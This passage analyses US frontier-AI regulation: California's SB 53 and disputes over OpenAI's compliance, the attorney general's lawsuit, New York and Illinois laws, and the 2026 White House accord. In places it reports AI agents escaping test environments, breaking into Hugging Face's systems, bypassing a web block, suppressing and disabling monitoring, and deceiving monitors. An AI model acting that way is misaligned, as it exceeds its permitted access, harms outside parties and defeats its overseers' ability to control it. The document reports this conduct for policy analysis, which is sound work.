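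Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure by developers, more outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Its historical cases included the tobacco industry, whose companies had known far more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. A disclosure law would have helped in that case because the companies already had the evidence.

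Singer and colleagues call the experts' approach "trust but verify". The state trusts AI companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Cuéllar also helped write the Carnegie report, so it is partly his own account of an approach he helped design. He has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

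SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure duties that July, after the experts had reported. That version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

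### OpenAI's request for a different route

On August 11, while legislators were still working on the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed either a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, made the proposal in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. OpenAI would have qualified easily, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models for national security risks.

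Lehane argued that overlapping rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them. He also wrote that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. He was probably right about the tests, since California has no obvious way to judge whether a model can produce classified information about nuclear weapons. Duplicate paperwork also costs companies money.

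But his proposal would have rewarded a company for signing a document, whether or not it did what the document required. Even in the EU, signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory had neglected its duties, California would have had to rely on the EU to act. The federal agreement was narrower still. Lehane described it as covering capabilities related to national security, and it would not have given employees a protected way to report a concern.

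The legislature adopted only a small part of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that opts for the federal rule and then breaks it also violates SB 53. This removes some duplication, but signing up to the federal rule does not count as complying with it.

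### Binding a company to its own framework

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties are these:

| Duty | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
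| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish and justify a material change within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a model | All frontier developers | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
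| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Let risk staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | At all times |

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to do about each topic. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

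*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes a catastrophic risk under SB 53 as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The statute also counts serious injuries toward the 50. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

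A basic transparency report includes information such as a model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside involvement. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They send the summaries about internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, and these stay confidential. This requirement covers models like Anthropic's Model 2, although the state receives only a summary of what the company chose to assess.

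SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer in another role who finds a problem has less protection under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower law may help.

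Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53's disclosure and framework rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine a company 3%. Companies may therefore worry more about bad publicity, or about evidence that helps someone else's lawsuit, than about the fine.

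This design avoids much of the measurement gap. Legislators did not have to decide how much ability to write malicious code is too much, because each company had already set its own limit. A court would only have to decide whether the company did what it wrote. But a company takes a legal risk if it writes "we will run this test before every release" and almost none if it writes "we may consider further testing", so SB 53 could discourage the precise promises that are easiest to enforce. Zhu found that companies often weakened their frameworks without telling anyone. The 30-day rule makes that harder, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

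### The February dispute over an ambiguous promise

The first accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as the company's first to reach "High" on cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misalignment, such as the model acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

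OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Nolan, the company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from tests and internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

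Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify changes to its framework, but the company can claim that it only clarified the framework and changed nothing. A promise doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can decide what the promise means on the day it comes due.

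OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed on the facts. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and used tests of related abilities as proxies while it worked on better methods. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, the safeguards depended on an ability it could not measure with confidence. A careful framework would specify what happens when such a test is inconclusive. Otherwise the company can treat a lack of proof of danger as a reason to go ahead.

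OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether officials had accepted OpenAI's reading, rejected it or never examined it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

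### The September dispute over missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. In it, the company said it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk and assign each a tier from one to three, with different safeguards for each tier. The four were cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU code requires signatories to assess the same four, so OpenAI seems to have written one document with both governments in mind.

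On September 14, Forlini reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of having since broken the law at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, which describe the models and their safety tests, contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. The two frameworks overlap on weapons and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had published a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. This omission is the hardest to excuse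 because OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment that July.

The September complaint is stronger than the February one because it needs less interpretation. Anyone can check whether a system card lists four tiers, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately. If it did not, it broke the promise in its framework. If it did but left them out, it may have broken the separate duty to summarize its assessments and their results in a transparency report. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the tiers.

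Estimating the possible fine is easier than proving a violation. The maximum is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counts separately. A developer might argue that SB 53 defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks, so a promise about ordinary manipulation may fall outside it. That defense would not help with loss of control, because the statute lists a model's evasion of control among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

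Johnston summarized the principle for Forlini: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that finds its own rules impractical can change them and give a reason. OpenAI could have removed the tiers from its framework in June, and critics would have seen the change and objected. That would have been better than leaving a commitment in force without any public sign of having followed it.

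### An intrusion below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold, Pho reports, though it looked like the sort of event the state had created its reporting rule for.

The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains how this could happen. It covers only four situations:

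1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

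Under the third item, a developer that loses control of a model has nothing to report if nobody is hurt, even if the model breaks into another company's computers. The second item requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and it requires the model to use deception against the developer, so it may not cover an agent that simply finds a way out of a badly sealed test environment.

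The EU's definition of a serious incident depends less on physical injury, and OpenAI did report the event there. The contrast with automated vehicles is sharper. NHTSA generally requires a report of any robotaxi crash that causes more than $1,000 in property damage, while California's threshold for property damage from AI is $1 billion.

A high threshold has some advantages, because developers run enormous numbers of tests, and reports of agents that tried a forbidden command and failed could overwhelm a small state office. But as NHTSA's crash investigations show, regulators can learn from smaller incidents. For AI, near misses may be nearly all the evidence there is. If a rule mainly collects reports of deaths and injuries, the state will learn very little until the harm the law is meant to prevent has begun.

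SB 1047 would probably have covered the intrusion if the models were large enough. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, and the events of July support him, at least on reporting.

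By late August, OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. By then the company had a good deal to gain from rules that would also bind its competitors, but that does not make the request wrong. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that the state will have to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential.

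### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes in its caption: the Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53.

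The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" includes breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case as one of the laws OpenAI allegedly broke, but the deception claims do not depend on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the July intrusion days later, from Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

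A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The concept is centuries old and was usually applied to problems such as polluted rivers or blocked roads, though California counties and cities have also used it against makers of lead paint. It suits this case because a court can order someone to stop creating a danger before it causes a disaster. The state doesn't have to show that 50 people died, or that the experimental models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

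Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the total could be much larger, because a court might count one misleading statement as many violations if many customers relied on it. A court order would probably matter more than the money, because it could set conditions for how OpenAI tests its models.

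To write such an order, a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate containment and monitoring, and no technical standard specifies this for an AI agent that is good at finding software flaws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta comparing the case to cars and toys and saying that companies should not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. In a case about a car, a judge can consult decades of crash tests and federal standards. Here, each side will bring its own experts, and OpenAI employs many of the people who know most about the question. The state's argument is easier to make where it can hold OpenAI to safeguards the company described.

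Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. Pusateri's objection to the state's choice of defendant is reasonable, but it is a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people, since a risk common to the whole industry gives a company more reason to describe its precautions accurately.

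Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a single case, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows private suits, but the groups must first show that the defendants' conduct cost them money or property. That may be difficult for organizations whose main concern is a disaster that has not happened.

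The attorney general's suit also shows how little the state had learned through SB 53. By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details about all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. Still, if none of the 80 losses of control injured anyone, SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of them.

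Some of the allegations come close to the one kind of near miss the law covers. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehavior and try to deceive monitors. If that happened outside a test designed to provoke it, the remaining question under SB 53 is whether it showed a "materially" greater risk of catastrophe. There is no agreed way to measure that increase. The state tried to write a reporting rule that did not depend on evaluation, but its definition of a near miss depends on this measurement.

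If a court accepts the theory of deception in this case, a company's published safety promises may be enforceable under ordinary consumer law, even in states without a frontier AI law and for models below SB 53's threshold. The White House commitments of 2023 would then have had more legal weight than they appeared to. Company lawyers would probably respond by making future promises vaguer, which SB 53 also encourages. Minimum requirements for what a framework must promise would counter this, but California has none.

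### How much computing the statute counts

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by size, but he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some leading ones, fell below that threshold, which suggests that Newsom's original objection was sound.

The statute counts more than the first training run. It includes the computing for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is

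8 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 9.5 × 10²⁵

which is just below the threshold. If the company then improves the model with another round of reinforcement learning that takes 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the improved version is a frontier model. The text does not mention failed experiments, or the computing that another model used to produce training data. Companies could therefore reach different totals for similar work. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of the later training that the statute counts, a few of Anthropic's models may be covered after all, but it is unlikely that most of them are.

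Anthropic itself is still subject to the law, since one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote only that most of its 2026 models were below. But the main duties concern frontier models. Anthropic would not need to publish a transparency report for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and if that model caused a critical safety incident, the law would only encourage Anthropic to report it. The same model would be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

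So far the gap has had little practical effect. Developers publish system cards for their main models anyway, and OpenAI answered both of the Midas Project's accusations by saying it had complied, without claiming that its models were too small. But compliance out of habit is close to voluntary, because a company under pressure could still make that claim, and developers seldom publish the training compute figures that outsiders would need to check it.

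Better algorithms will widen the gap. If, hypothetically, they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but these take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The EU can act faster because the Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold.

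California could lower its threshold to 10²⁵ operations with little harm to startups, because the $500 million revenue test already spares them the heavier duties. That would help for a few years. The experts who advised Newsom warned against relying on training compute alone and favored combining it with other measures. One option is to cover every model that a large developer considers among its most capable, regardless of the compute used to train it. This would rely on the company to judge its models honestly, but that judgment would be harder to dispute than an unpublished total of operations.

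### New York's deadline and Illinois's audits

Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and both states went further in one respect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows five times as long. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and New York has already opened registration for covered companies.

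A shorter deadline is useful if an incident is still going on, or if other companies can protect themselves once they hear of it. Earlier first reports will contain more mistakes, a problem NHTSA dealt with by having companies send updates. But a shorter deadline makes no difference for an incident that falls outside the definition of "critical safety incident". If New York interprets that term as California did in July, its officials will not hear about a similar intrusion, whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days.

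Illinois addressed the lack of checking with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California dropped its audit requirement during the negotiations over SB 53, and the checking there has so far been done mostly by a small nonprofit that reads public documents and a prosecutor using a subpoena.

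An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have resolved the September dispute quickly by checking whether the company had assigned risk tiers to GPT-6 Astra. This kind of audit needs no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. The February dispute would have been harder to resolve, because it required judging whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy, and two competent auditors might have disagreed. Illinois has until 2028 to reduce such disagreements. It also has to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, perhaps by paying the auditors itself, as in the environmental trials.

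## The White House accord of September 2026 and the bill blocked the same day

On September 29, 2026, President Trump got six companies to promise outside audits like those Illinois will require, but no law backed the promises. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a bill that would have required 45 days of access to new models before their release. In December, the federal government and the companies agreed on the first deadlines for meeting the promises.

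### What the six companies signed

Trump and the companies' leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting at the White House. The agreement is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

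Half of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had acted outside set limits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

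The text takes up about a page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
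2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls "are operating as intended".
4. **Board review.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

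The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

This goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Those focused on testing systems before release, while the first layer also applies during training, when several of the recent incidents would have been easier to prevent. But Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already used several of these practices, and that the practices did not always work. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

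The second layer started badly. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Some OpenAI employees evidently saw the danger but lacked the power to make executives act on it. The companies promised to "empower" their internal teams, but the accord does not give those teams the right to stop a test or a release.

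The accord also does not set a penalty, name an enforcer or require anyone to publish an audit. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it would be the natural federal agency to act if a company publicly promised an audit and did not have one.

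Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that the models are "very complex" and very hard for an outsider to get into. This uses the measurement gap as an argument against regulation. The argument is awkward for the agreement because its third layer depends on outsiders being able to get into the models.

### The dates agreed in December

The September text contained no deadlines. On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force met the six companies on December 3, and the White House published the agreed dates that evening:

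| Promise | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum is, and when the full controls must work |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | Whether it can overrule executives |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | What the auditor must test, what it may see, when it must finish, and whether it can publish |
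| Board review | Aim for a committee meeting by January 31, 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The auditor's task is the least settled part. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked as intended. According to the White House statement of December, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor of controls might check that an alarm goes off whenever an AI agent tries to reach the internet from a test, while an auditor of model safety would also have to judge how dangerous the agent is if the alarm fails. Nobody has a settled method for judging that.

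A company must hire its auditor by the end of December but does not need minimum standards for its controls until the end of January, which makes the auditor's first month harder. Each company also writes its own standards, so auditors at two companies could both report full compliance after checking quite different things.

A common standard would help. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. Those executives mostly buy AI products, so they probably care most about whether a finished product is safe to use. The September signatories promised broader controls, which have to cover training as well.

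The outside audit may change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have embedded assessors, but the promise could have more effect at companies without them. The word "hire" is ambiguous, because METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments. A company that chooses and pays its auditor creates the conflict of interest that the environmental audit trials found.

Journalists disagree about how firm the dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, calls the pledges voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Stan's description is more accurate. The dates are still an improvement, because from January 1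 anyone can ask each company whether it has an auditor, which is much easier to answer than whether its models are safe.

### The bill and the 45 days

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the Senate to pass a law instead. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board and required developers to give 45 days of access to a new model before releasing it. Warner sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. Because a single objection is enough, this doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

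Warner promised on October 1 to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate passed two of his less contentious bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

Forty-five calendar days, or about 32 business days, is long by the standards of outside testing. METR had ten business days to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A legal right of access would also have made assessors less dependent on the company's goodwill.

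The bill's weakness is that the 45 days depend on a release. They would have come too late for the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing, and would never apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The companies' promise is broader here, because their controls are supposed to operate during training. However, a company can abandon the promise without breaking any law, whereas the bill would have made access a legal duty.

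Mandatory waiting also has drawbacks. A 45-day wait before each of OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2026 would have forced the company to rearrange its schedule, while a competitor abroad would not have had to wait. The value of the delay depends largely on whether testers would find anything serious, which is hard to predict while the tests are immature.

### Cause or coincidence

The timeline suggests that the accord did not cause the bill to be blocked, although both events fell on the same day. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) reports that by September 24 Warner was already planning to ask the Senate to pass a bill on testing before release, so he was not reacting to the accord. The opposition dated from even earlier. Two weeks before the signing, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described a Congress without a consensus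 and a president who remained opposed to regulation.

Other bills had also stalled. Members of Congress had introduced dozens by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own proposal, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

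The best evidence is *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on the morning of September 29, before the companies signed anything. It reported that negotiations between the two parties had stalled and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. The accord therefore cannot have caused the breakdown, although senators may have known that some agreement with the companies was coming.

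It is more likely that both the accord and the block resulted from the president's opposition to new regulation, which made a voluntary agreement attractive to the White House and gave Republican senators little reason to let a bill through. Showing that the accord contributed to the block would require evidence beyond their timing, such as Cruz relying on the accord in his objection or a senator dropping support for the bill after the accord.

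The accord could still influence the next vote. Opponents of Warner's bill can now argue that the companies have already agreed to outside audits, which would have been hard to argue convincingly in August.

### A start or a substitute for law

Several signatories and supporters of the accord describe it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, also called it only "a start". Their case is that Congress could not agree on a law, so in September the practical alternative to a voluntary agreement was no agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive".

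Some defenders go further and prefer self-regulation for its own sake. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the document as a path toward a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step". Londono also acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

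Critics fear that no further steps will follow this first one. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's risks is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and changes to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. In this view, a promise doesn't change the incentives, because a company that cuts corners to release a model first still benefits while other people suffer much of the harm.

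The accord's text supports both readings. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the measures whether or not a law required them. But they set no date or condition for asking Congress to act. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the president's advisers regard the accord as the policy, it is hard to see who in the executive branch would propose codifying the measures.

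The defenders are right that the accord did not displace a federal law in September, since none was close to passing. Their case will weaken if the companies keep citing a deadlock that they or their allies in the White House help to maintain. The signatories could answer this objection by publicly supporting a bill that makes the four layers compulsory. Such a bill would add little burden if they intend to keep their promises anyway.

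Meanwhile, liability is developing without help from Congress. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against unauthorized computer access. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### What should come next

Amodei proposed a much stricter plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Congress would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the plan a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

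The waiting period addresses the gap in Warner's bill because it applies to internal use. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model and normally uses the latest one immediately to help build its successor. With a 90-day wait, the company would have to use the older model for the first three quarters of that work, and assessors would have that time to examine the new one before it influenced anything important.

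Such a rule must define "much stronger", and the dispute over perplexity shows how difficult that is. A rough definition might be good enough here, because applying it wrongly would cause a delay of three months at most. A power to block training needs better evidence, because it carries the long-standing risks of licensing. If officials stop a safe project, the company may lose a lot of money, and if they approve a dangerous one, its developers can cite the approval in their defence.

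Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, but that does not commit them to the legislation he proposed in November. Sacks rejected the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that large companies can burden smaller rivals.

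The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a startup can. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier labs, and a waiting period would slow Anthropic too whenever it built a much stronger model. The charge is also hard to reconcile with support for the accord, which lets six companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors. That gives companies more control over the rules than Amodei's plan would.

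The draft Great American AI Act raises the separate question of whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Supporters of preemption want companies to face one national set of rules. In 2025 Cruz championed a moratorium on state AI laws, but that July senators voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill.

The loss from preemption would depend on which federal duties replaced the state ones. If Congress overrode the states and left only the accord in place, the public could lose the enforceable duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress combined preemption with something like Amodei's plan, developers would face stricter duties than any state imposes now, and it would be fair to offer them a single set of rules in return. It is therefore hard to settle preemption separately from the federal duties. Disagreement over preemption also helped to defeat the recombinant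 DNA bills of the 1970s.

Democrats will lead the Congress that meets in January 2027, and others are already trying to influence its agenda. LaCasse reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter asking for immediate legislation, including safety disclosures and a standalone AI regulator. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made a narrower request, asking Clayton's task force to speed up defensive AI tools and establish strong security standards for autonomous agents. Such standards would also give the accord's auditors something to test against.

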